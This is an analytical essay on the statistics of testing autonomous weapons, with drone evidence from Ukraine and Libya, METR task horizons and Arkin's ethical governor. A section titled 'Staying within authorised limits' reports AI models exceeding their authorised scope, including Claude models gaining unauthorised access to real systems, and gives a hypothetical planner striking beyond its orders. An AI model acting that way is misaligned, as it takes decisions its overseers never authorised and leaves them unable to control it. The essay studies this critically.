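To bring the 16% down to 1%, the classifier would have to raise only one-nineteenth as many false alarms as one that is already right 99% of the time. If it still detects 99% of combatants, it flags 49.5 of them. For civilians to make up 1% of those flagged, there must be one civilian for every 99 combatants, which means half a civilian out of 950. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. A classifier this reliable would come close to the rate that Simpson and Müller suggested might in principle be permissible.

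The relationship behind these figures is short:

civilians flagged per combatant flagged = (false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate) × (civilians present ÷ combatants present)

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Civilians as a share of those flagged, at 99% accuracy | False-alarm rate needed to make that share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% |

Engineers can improve only the ratio of false alarms to detections. The commander determines the ratio of civilians to combatants by choosing where to send the weapon, and in these examples that choice matters as much as a hundredfold improvement in the software. A classifier that would be acceptable against a column of troops could be disastrous in a market town. In a counterinsurgency, the commander also has to guess this ratio, because nobody knows how many of the 1,000 people are combatants.

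The calculation covers a single look. If the drone returned every day for 30 days and its errors were independent, a civilian with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm would have a 26% chance of at least one. In practice the errors would probably not be independent. The same people, such as a herdsman who carries a rifle, would trigger false alarms repeatedly, while most of their neighbours would never trigger one.

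### How many clean trials

A developer who claims a false-alarm rate of 0.05% has to prove it, which is difficult because such failures are rare. Surgeons have the same problem. When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported series of operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that the risk was still not zero. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is greater than 30.

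The rule follows from the probability that a weapon passes every trial. If it fails with probability p in each trial, its probability of completing n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when p is small. For example, a weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing. So 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

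To show the 0.05% rate in the example above, testers would have to run the classifier on about 5,700 civilians without one false alarm. For the district with 10 combatants, they would need about 30,000 civilians.

These are minimum numbers. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the one-in-1,000 claim from 3,000 to about 4,700. Developers may be tempted to fix the fault that caused the failure, start again and report only the run with no failures. If the fixes do nothing, a weapon with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Testers have to know about every run, including those the developer abandoned.

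The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative. Three thousand frames of one man crossing a field on one afternoon are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the trials are easier than the real task, they establish a failure rate only for the easier task.

### The experience with self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

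That is the easiest case, because it assumes perfect performance during the test. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. That would take about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% better, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference between machine and human performance takes more evidence to detect.

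Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. Testing works well for frequent, minor failures but badly for the rare, terrible ones that people care about most.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputed the scale of these numbers. He calculated that millions of miles would be enough to meet a target for fatal crashes in California, the United States and China, but that Sweden would require 1.9 billion because its human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and the human benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that many crashes go unreported and that the American fatality rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million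 miles between 1994 and 2013.

Showing that a machine does better than humans is demanding for weapons as well as cars, even though three thousand trials look easy beside 275 million miles and an army might accept a failure rate per attack that would be absurd per mile. In the invented figures used earlier to compare policies, humans with machine advice caused 15 wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks, so a machine that caused 12 would be 20% better. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that difference would take about 8,200 attacks, if each death counts as a separate failure and the army already knows the human rate exactly. No army knows that rate, whereas developers of self-driving cars can at least look up how often people crash.

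### Why war breaks the assumptions

*Test data are scarce and unlike real attacks.* Nobody can stage thousands of real attacks among real civilians, so testers use actors, dummies and simulations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the realism, availability and adequacy of data among the problems testers face, and warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. A large number of trials can still include few of a particular kind. Suppose that 3,000 clean trials include only 60 with farmers carrying long tools. The full set shows a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but the trials with those farmers show only that their rate is below 5%. The 5% limit is the relevant one if the weapon is used in a farming district at harvest time.

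Self-driving developers avoid part of the problem by putting a trained driver behind the wheel and working out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. An army could do something similar by having a model record which targets it would choose while people make the actual decisions. This would produce realistic trials at no extra risk to anyone, but they would be hard to score. It is clear whether a car hit something, but after a strike, investigators may never establish whether the person killed was a fighter. If the army assumes he was, it will record its own mistakes as correct decisions and score the model as correct when it makes the same ones.

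An enemy, unlike the weather, will study a weapon and look for its weaknesses. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that an army that rushes AI into the field will discover faults there, because "the adversary always gets a vote". Suppose that one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a classifier mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle. This would hardly affect the failure rate in random testing. But an enemy who discovers the pattern, and who would benefit from the outrage if a weapon hit a school bus, can paint it on every bus in the city. The failure rate that matters is therefore the rate in the worst conditions the enemy can create. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but a clean result shows only that those people found nothing in the time they had.

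*Software changes.* A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Once engineers retrain the model, earlier trials count only to the extent that testers can show the new version behaves like the old one. The army also has to keep updating the model to remove weaknesses that the enemy has found. If it updates every two weeks and each version needs 3,000 new trials, testers must run more than 200 a day. If it stops updating, the earlier test results remain valid, but the enemy understands the model better every month.

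*Every unit may run the same model.* Suppose that 1,000 drones each make one decision a day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. On average there is one wrongful attack a day. If the errors are independent, a day with ten or more will come about once in nine million days. But if all the drones run one model and the errors come from one trigger, such as a new kind of civilian truck, there may be no errors on 999 days and 1,000 on the next, which is still an average of one a day. Soldiers with the same training can also make the same mistake, but a thousand of them are unlikely to make it at the same time.

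Correlation also reduces the value of evidence. If 1,000 identical drones fly over one town for a day and none makes an error, testers have learned only about that town on that day, so they cannot put n = 1,000 into the formula. Different models can also fail together if they depend on each other's output. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, wrote in 2023 that military testers must account for effects that cascade from one AI system to another.

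### What testers can still show

In the same report, the National Academies concluded that the Department of the Air Force could not adopt AI successfully unless it became much better at testing. The 2025 guidebook describes newer methods for autonomous systems, including tests in which people act as the enemy, software that keeps a system within limits while it runs, continued testing after an army has accepted a system, and certification for particular tasks. According to the guidebook, however, the requirements testers receive are often incomplete, subjective or untestable.

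Better laboratory measurements won't necessarily solve this. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. It also asked officials to translate principles such as equitability into quantities that testers can measure. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found that the Department of Defense lacked standardised and enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses.

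Those uses are the hardest case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that testers make about the system under test. All eight are less likely to hold for agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps, choosing sources and tools and remembering what it has done. For instance, testers assume that they can specify the inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change to the system.

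The assumption about declared changes fails for a system that has memory. Richard and colleagues describe a system that tracks ships at sea and passes its picture of them from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with observations, and what it stores affects what it does later. It is then no longer the system that testers examined, but no rule triggers a new test because its software hasn't changed. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system, but it would also erase the picture that the system is there to maintain. If several agents share a memory, their behaviour can also shift together, in a way that watching any one of them would not reveal.

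Grading is harder too. In another example from Richard and colleagues, a system proposes to reassign two units. One is a maintenance unit that moves between support areas. The other is screening the main force, and reassigning it would remove that protection an hour before the force is most vulnerable. A tester who samples one case from the category "unit reassignments" could pick the harmless one and pass both. Testers can use a language model to grade the whole sequence of steps, but the researchers cite evidence that its grades may change when testers reword the instructions without changing their meaning.

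Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe. The methods may support narrower claims as they mature. Testers might show that a system is fit for one role within a declared set of conditions, that software checks the system's most consequential actions against explicit rules before the system takes them, and that its results vary from run to run by a known amount. Makers of self-driving cars already declare the weather, roads and speeds for which they designed a vehicle. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance because the enemy is trying to create conditions outside the declared set.

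The review relies on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the difficulties from the nature of the systems and did not test for them. They also studied command systems, many of which only advise people. Several of their objections do not apply to a missile with a narrow target profile and no memory, which is a reason to prefer simple weapons if an army has autonomous ones at all.

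They also argue that some evidence can come only from systems in service, so officials must keep reconsidering whether to field a system. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar view about cars and recommended pilot studies, with rules that change as results come in. This is sensible, but in war it means testing the system partly on people who live near the targets, who have not agreed to take part and may have no way to report a failure. An army that plans to learn from experience should be able to state how many deaths among them it would accept in the process.

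### Choosing the threshold

Even perfect tests would yield only an error rate. Somebody still has to decide what rate is low enough.

The obvious threshold is parity with humans, which fits Arkin's argument. But the human rate is hard to measure, and parity would also have the odd effect of requiring less of the machine where people perform worse, as Young's figures for Sweden illustrate. If parity were the only rule, an army with brutal and careless troops could lawfully field a worse weapon than a disciplined army could. Civilians facing the brutal army might still be better off with the machine, but the rule would hold that army to a lower standard because of its past misconduct.

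A fixed ceiling avoids this. A government might rule that civilians may make up no more than 1% of the people a weapon attacks, whatever soldiers would have done. The rule would be the same for every army, and testers could aim at a known number. But the ceiling would sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If the only alternative is unaided soldiers who would kill four times as many civilians as the machine, more civilians will die if the ceiling excludes the machine. More will also die if a machine that just meets the ceiling replaces soldiers who would have done better. Requiring a weapon to satisfy both the ceiling and the comparison with soldiers solves only the second problem.

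One ceiling for all errors would also hide who suffers them. A weapon that wrongly kills ten civilians and ten of the army's own soldiers has the same total as one that kills 19 civilians and one soldier. The army has an incentive to build the second. It can give its troops beacons that prevent the weapon from firing at them, while civilians have no beacons and no say in the design. Separate ceilings would stop engineers from offsetting more deaths in one group with fewer in the other, but would not determine how the two ceilings should compare. Soldiers accept some danger as part of their role, which is a reason for a stricter limit on civilian deaths, but commanders also have special duties to the people they send into battle. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, groups of civilians who run unusual risks, such as the armed herdsmen, may need their own ceiling.

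The acceptable error rate could also depend on whether anyone can undo the error. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be fine for pointing a camera but is far too high for deciding whom to kill. If an army has time to wait, it can check flagged people again before attacking. In the district with 50 combatants, a second check with the same accuracy would reduce the number of flagged civilians from 9.5 to about 0.1, provided that its errors were independent of the first check's. If the second check used the same camera and the same model, it might repeat every mistake.

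Engineers cannot choose among these thresholds on technical grounds, nor can they decide on those grounds how cautious a classifier should be, although that setting looks entirely technical. Suppose they can make the 99% classifier more cautious, so that it flags only 80% of combatants but just 0.05% of civilians. In the same district, the cautious setting flags 40 combatants and about half a civilian. The original setting flags 9.5 more combatants and 9 more civilians. Any choice of setting, even an unexamined default, implies a judgement about whether those extra combatants are worth almost one civilian each. That depends on what the combatants would otherwise do, and on whether civilians' lives may be traded in this way at all.

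A ceiling on false alarms could at most justify deploying the weapon. It would not permit anyone to attack a person they know to be a civilian, even if that month's false alarms were still below the ceiling. A low false-alarm rate also does not show that a weapon's attacks would be proportionate. Testers can score distinction because each person either is or is not a lawful target, even if it is hard to establish which, but there are no agreed correct answers against which to score proportionality.

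The level of confidence is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock point out that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, whereas 95% and 99% are common elsewhere. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 at these levels takes about 700, 3,000 and 4,600 failure-free trials respectively. A lenient standard makes an army more likely to field a weapon that is worse than it believes, while a strict one makes it more likely to hold back a weapon that would have saved lives. Kalra and Paddock call both errors serious, but think needless delay may worry people less. In war, the two errors also harm different people, since approving a weapon too early harms civilians near the target, while delay may lead to the deaths of soldiers or other civilians. How much proof to demand therefore depends on a moral judgment about how to weigh those lives against each other, which trials can't provide.

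## How reliable today's systems are

Armies already use autonomous functions in combat, but nobody has published nearly enough trials to support a serious claim about error rates. The existing evidence concerns two technologies that people often treat as one. A perception model is a small program on board a weapon that finds and follows objects in a camera image. A frontier model usually runs in a data centre and can read, reason and plan.

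Suppose an army wants to cut off the enemy's fuel. A frontier model could go through thousands of intercepted messages, work out which road the tankers use, and propose how many drones to send and when. A perception model on each drone would then pick out a tanker on that road and keep it centred in the camera image as the drone dived. The perception model might mistake a milk lorry for a fuel tanker, while the frontier model might misread a message and send every drone to the wrong road, where each would attack whatever looked most like a tanker.

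Perception models in Ukraine are small because they have to run on cheap chips. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes companies that train them on small datasets and retrain them often. One firm's module, which includes a camera, computer and software, costs $50 to $100. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. It may recognize a tanker without recognizing that the tanker is delivering water to a hospital.

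### Drones that finish an attack alone

Most drone autonomy in Ukraine covers only the last stretch of a flight. A pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target, selects the target on a screen and hands control to the software. This defeats jammers, which otherwise cut the radio link just as the drone gets close.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones aimed at warehouses where Ukrainian troops believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Lipa, a second pilot, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee. After he and his navigator agreed on the building, he flicked a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers.

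People had chosen the building, but after the link was lost, neither man could have called off the attack if a family had walked out.

Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Their agreement gives the estimate some support, but they use or sell the technology, and nobody ran a controlled trial. The 10–20% figure is also for ordinary pilots, while front-line operators put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%.

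The best-known figure for the Bumblebee is a direct-hit rate of over 70%, which DroneXL (2026) traces to a sales pamphlet. The claim that it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 also comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet, though pilots told The New York Times they had flown thousands more since.

The maker and users of the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, report very different hit rates. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays a German newspaper's report of a Ukrainian document in which the drone hit its target in five of 14 cases. According to the document, unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls contributed more to the failures than Russian defences did. Helsing said the drone had hit close to 100% of the time in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. According to Kyiv Post, the company also rejected many of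 the findings in a separate Bloomberg report on the drone's failures, and said it was confident that test performance would carry over to the battlefield.

| Weapon | Reported success | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, ordinary pilots | 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Small drones, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, in CSIS |
| Drones with on-board guidance | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |
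| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet, in DroneXL |
| HX-2 in combat | 5 of 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi |
| HX-2 in trials | Close to 100% | The maker, in Militarnyi |

Fourteen attacks are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%, so the results are incompatible with a rate near 100% in those conditions. The most likely explanation is that both HX-2 figures are roughly right and that hitting targets was much easier in the trials than in the war.

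Technicians in one of Ukraine's most advanced brigades told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. This seems to contradict the interviews that put guided drones well ahead of the best pilots, but jamming could explain the difference. A good pilot can steer into a tank's weak point when the link is clear but hits nothing when it is lost. If so, on-board guidance has the greatest advantage when the link fails, which is also when the argument for autonomy was strongest.

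The people who supply these figures also define a hit loosely. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably strike the tank or trench somewhere. That may be accurate enough to disable a tank, but it gives less assurance that people nearby will be unharmed.

More importantly, a hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the target a person selected. None of the figures in the table measures how many civilians the software would select for every combatant if it chose the targets itself.

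Tests that reporters have watched were fairly easy. The New York Times followed one by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, whose module, after several versions, could steer a drone over the last two kilometres of its flight. An unarmed drone chased a black car along farm roads for half an hour, and the driver never got away. But the test took place in daylight, the car was slow, and there were no trees, power lines or other traffic in the way.

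In July 2026, Janes' *Special Report* (2026) described American soldiers testing a new version of the Bumblebee against other small drones at Fort Benning, Georgia. It brought several down, but it lost its lock on one target and, in a handful of attempts, flew past the other drone before eventually hitting it. Low flights were harder because the software struggled to pick out a drone against trees. An army official saw significant improvement over nine weeks, but a sergeant major involved in the evaluation said the technology was "definitely not there yet". A combatant in a street is much harder to recognise than a small drone against blue sky.

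### Drones that choose their own targets

In 2025 CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine and that people still decided on each attack, but that conclusion is now out of date.

According to Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, Ukraine's Hornet drones fly toward a rough target area more than 100 miles away, and AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown says the AI was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If no operator approves the individual targets during the flight, the Hornet is a fully autonomous weapon.

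The scale is new as well. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at about 0.5% of the total. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

Ten thousand flights would be enough to demonstrate a failure rate well below one in 1,000, if someone could check the result of each. That is hard when a drone destroys itself 200 kilometres away in enemy-held territory, leaving its owner little to inspect. Neither account gives a hit rate or an error rate for the software's choices, so heavy use shows only that an army finds the weapon useful.

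The best-documented failure so far is the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, in which a Russian drone picked its own target at a petrol station, probably propane tanks, and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the finding that this was the first documented attack by a drone of this kind to kill civilians. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, the drone exploded near its chosen target without reaching it. Ukrainian officials said code recovered from the drone's computer listed the kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack.

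If the officials are right about the tanks, the recognition software probably worked as its makers intended. People sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city and the weapon missed, and a better classifier would not have prevented either. The findings call for some caution because they come from one side in the war and from experts who examined the wreckage, but the physical evidence is fairly strong. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* notes that the recovered drones had no communication antennas, so it is hard to see how a pilot could have been steering.

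Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said the tests had killed no civilians, but he was not a neutral party.

### What happened in Libya

Many discussions of autonomous weapons start with a case from 2020, when a Turkish-made drone called the Kargu-2 may have attacked soldiers in Libya. The claim comes from a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo. The panel wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys, using remotely operated combat aircraft *or* lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

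The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked, and a weapon that can attack without a link may still have had one. The panel mentions "significant casualties" in its next paragraph, but there it is describing the other side's air-defence systems. Connecticut Public (2021) pointed out that the report never says explicitly that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn, the researcher who helped to make the case famous, also said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people."

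The panel established only that the transfer of Kargu-2 drones to Libya violated the embargo and that Turkey was responsible. The manufacturer, STM, advertises an autonomous attack mode, but nobody has publicly shown that an operator switched it on or that anyone died as a result. Wreckage seldom reveals which setting the operator chose, even when it reveals what the drone could do. In the 2026 Zaporizhzhia case, the missing antennas provide some of that information, which makes it much better evidence than the Libyan case.

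Neither case provides evidence about error rates. Even if a Kargu-2 did attack soldiers by itself, one attack with an unknown outcome would not show how well it could tell soldiers from civilians.

### Fooling the software

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage. CSIS reports that AI can spot decoys that deceive the human eye, but also that decoys confuse target-recognition software. Both findings may well be true, depending on how recently engineers retrained the software on the enemy's latest decoys. The same report lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities among the conditions that make recognition worse, but gives no error rates for them.

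Controlled experiments on deception are older and mostly took place outside the military. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a computed pattern on its shell. It still looked like a turtle to people, but a standard image classifier took it for a rifle from almost every angle. The researchers designed the pattern with full access to the classifier, which an enemy would not normally have. An enemy that captured a drone with unencrypted software would have much the same access. Ukrainian firms encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it, and this should also make such attacks harder.

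Soldiers can also defeat a detector without using a computer. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect marines by having them walk around in front of it. They then asked eight marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

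This is an anecdote about one early system, and its makers could quickly have added somersaults and cardboard boxes to the training data. But the system had learned only what people look like when they walk, while any sentry would have been suspicious of a box moving across a field with laughter coming from inside. The same weakness can endanger civilians who are not trying to deceive anyone. For example, the training data may not include a woman crawling under a blanket to escape shelling.

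The lost locks at Fort Benning are more recent, but nobody there was trying to trick the software. A convincing result for 2026 would come from testers who spent weeks attacking a fielded weapon in every way they could think of and then published how often they succeeded. Governments have good reasons to keep such results secret, so outsiders cannot check any claim of robustness.

### Frontier models: what they can do and how dependably

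A frontier model would not normally steer a drone, so the relevant measure is how often it gets a long piece of work right, rather than its hit rate. The research organisation METR measures this with software tasks, and defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* at 50% is the length of task that it completes half the time.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about three hours at 80% success. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true gap may be wider.

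An army would want a success rate far above 80%. METR fits its curves by assuming, roughly, that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a constant factor, which is about 1.8 given the two figures above. If that pattern holds, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This extrapolation should not be taken too seriously, because METR designed its tasks to find out where models start to fail, and a few badly written ones could distort the result near 100%. It does show that models can handle only much shorter tasks when the work has to be right nearly every time.

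Planning a strike resembles a software project in that both have many steps, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it. In most other respects, software is easier. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and try again, and has no enemy trying to mislead them. Software testers also know what a correct answer looks like, while people judging a proposed attack often do not.

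The figures might also understate how well models would perform. Checking whether a vehicle is on a list of protected ambulances takes a person seconds, so a model with a modest time horizon could still do it very well. METR's success rates also count giving up and asking for help as a failure, the same as a confident mistake. In a military headquarters, asking for help is often the right thing to do, and confident mistakes are the failures that kill people.

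Transformer compares autonomous weapons with Waymo's self-driving taxis. Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data and then tested its cars rigorously under human supervision, and even now they drive only in carefully mapped places. Transformer says that nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons, and that general-purpose models would probably need similarly extensive training on battlefield data.

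### Staying within authorised limits

A model can be very good at a task and still do things that nobody authorised. For a weapon, this may be a more serious problem than poor performance, because the limits on time, area and target tie the machine's attacks to a commander's decision.

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

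None of these cases involved weapons, and outsiders have too little information to work out how often the models exceeded their limits. The companies were also looking for this behaviour, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on what it found. But the evidence counts against the common hope that models will become safe to trust simply by becoming more capable. A strong model that ignores its orders might find a way around the limits meant to contain it, while a weak one will usually achieve little.

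Suppose a commander tells a planning system to stop the enemy's fuel deliveries and to attack nothing east of the river. A system that obeys but misses half of the tankers has performed disappointingly. If it instead stops every tanker by also striking a depot east of the river, it has succeeded by the measure that most tests use, even though it made a decision it had no authority to make.

### Is "not reliable enough" a fair verdict?

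Amodei's claim was about frontier systems, which he said are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. In the same statement he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. So neither the success of the Bumblebee nor the deaths at Zaporizhzhia settles whether his claim is correct.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in how people see its models, but it is hard to say which way this biases the company. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026) reports that the refusal led to a dispute with the Pentagon and that downloads of Claude rose sharply. Missy Cummings, a former Navy combat pilot with less of a stake, welcomed the company's position but criticised the AI industry for overselling what these models can do. The same article reports experts' view that language models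 are prone to errors and unfit for high-risk situations such as war, but this is informed judgement with no measured error rate.

Some government officials think this kind of caution is unsuited to modern war. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, and one of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that his country had to field large numbers of AI-powered drones quickly or risk defeat. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and faces jamming every day, so it would be glib to answer him by demanding 3,000 clean trials.

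His argument is about necessity, however, which can at most justify using an unreliable weapon when the alternative is worse. It can't make the weapon reliable. An enemy's indifference to civilians also doesn't reduce the number that one's own weapons will kill. If Russia fields a drone with few safeguards for civilians, Ukraine may have a reason to field something quickly, but that doesn't help Ukrainian commanders predict what their own drone will do over a village.

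The argument from jamming also applies poorly to frontier models. A Bumblebee has about as much processing power as a small mobile phone, far too little to run a frontier model. If the model runs in a data centre, jamming that cuts off the pilot can also cut off the model. A frontier model could still plan the mission before take-off, or guide drones wherever the connection survives. But in the last minute of a jammed attack, when the case for letting the machine decide is strongest, the small perception model on the drone makes the decision.

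Amodei's claim is well supported if it means that nobody has shown frontier models to be reliable enough. Nobody has published the comparison needed to support the stronger claim that they would do worse than people at every task in an attack. The weaker claim is enough for a company deciding whether to supply a weapon, because the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use the model, not on the people near the target.

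Amodei gave this verdict in February 2026, and a claim about what models cannot yet do may be out of date within a year. METR measured Mythos Preview's longer horizon that May. But by September OpenAI was holding back a newer model because it did not stay within its limits, so since February models have mainly become more capable, not more dependable for a commander.

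## Whether the rules of war can be built into a machine

Even a drone that recognised every target and never exceeded its orders would still have to obey the law of war. One proposal is to build the rules into the machine. The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Arkin proposed in the hope of reducing civilian deaths. It sits between the software that proposes attacks and the weapons that carry them out. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

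### How the ethical governor works

The governor puts each proposed attack through a series of checks:

1. *Evidence.* Recognition software labels the target, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. If this is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the drone may not fire. The governor also turns its data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
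2. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares these statements with a list of forbidden attacks. Some prohibitions come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the rules of engagement for that mission. A single match blocks the attack.
3. *Obligations.* At least one rule of engagement must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". It is not enough that nothing forbids it.
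4. *Civilian harm.* Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor looks for the release point that would harm the fewest civilians. It then checks a table of how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, it tries the next weapon.
5. *Suppression.* If the attack fails any check, the governor blocks it. When a rule was the reason, it reports which one, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

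Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one mission, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi.

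The design lets operators override constraints. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman he hoped that sending a message to military lawyers for later review would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. He also said he did not know whether the Department of Defense would ever use the governor.

### An armed group beside a farmhouse

Suppose a drone finds six armed men standing beside a farmhouse with a family of five inside. The numbers here are invented. The recognition software classifies the men as combatants with 94% confidence, above the 90% threshold. The farmhouse is not a hospital or a monument, so no prohibition applies, and the rules of engagement require the drone to attack armed groups in that valley. The governor then evaluates each of the drone's three weapons from its least harmful release point.

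| Weapon | Chance of disabling the group | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 90% | 2.4 |
| Missile | 60% | 0.4 |
| Gun | 10% | 0.1 |

An officer has rated the importance of such groups as 2, which in Arkin's table permits only "low" civilian harm. If the army has defined low as less than 0.5 expected deaths and medium as 0.5 to 3, the governor rejects the bomb and lets the drone fire the missile.

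If the officer had entered 1, which permits no civilian harm, the governor would have blocked all three weapons. If the officer had entered 3, which permits medium harm, it would have selected the bomb, and expected civilian deaths would have been six times as high. The search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so the governor would not have evaluated the missile. Stopping there fits poorly with the duty to take precautions, though engineers could easily change the order of the search.

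The result also depends on the drone's information about the house. Suppose the army estimates only a 20% chance that anyone is at home. The bomb's expected toll then falls to 0.48 deaths, which counts as low. The governor therefore approves the bomb even at a rating of 2, although the family is in as much danger as before if it is at home.

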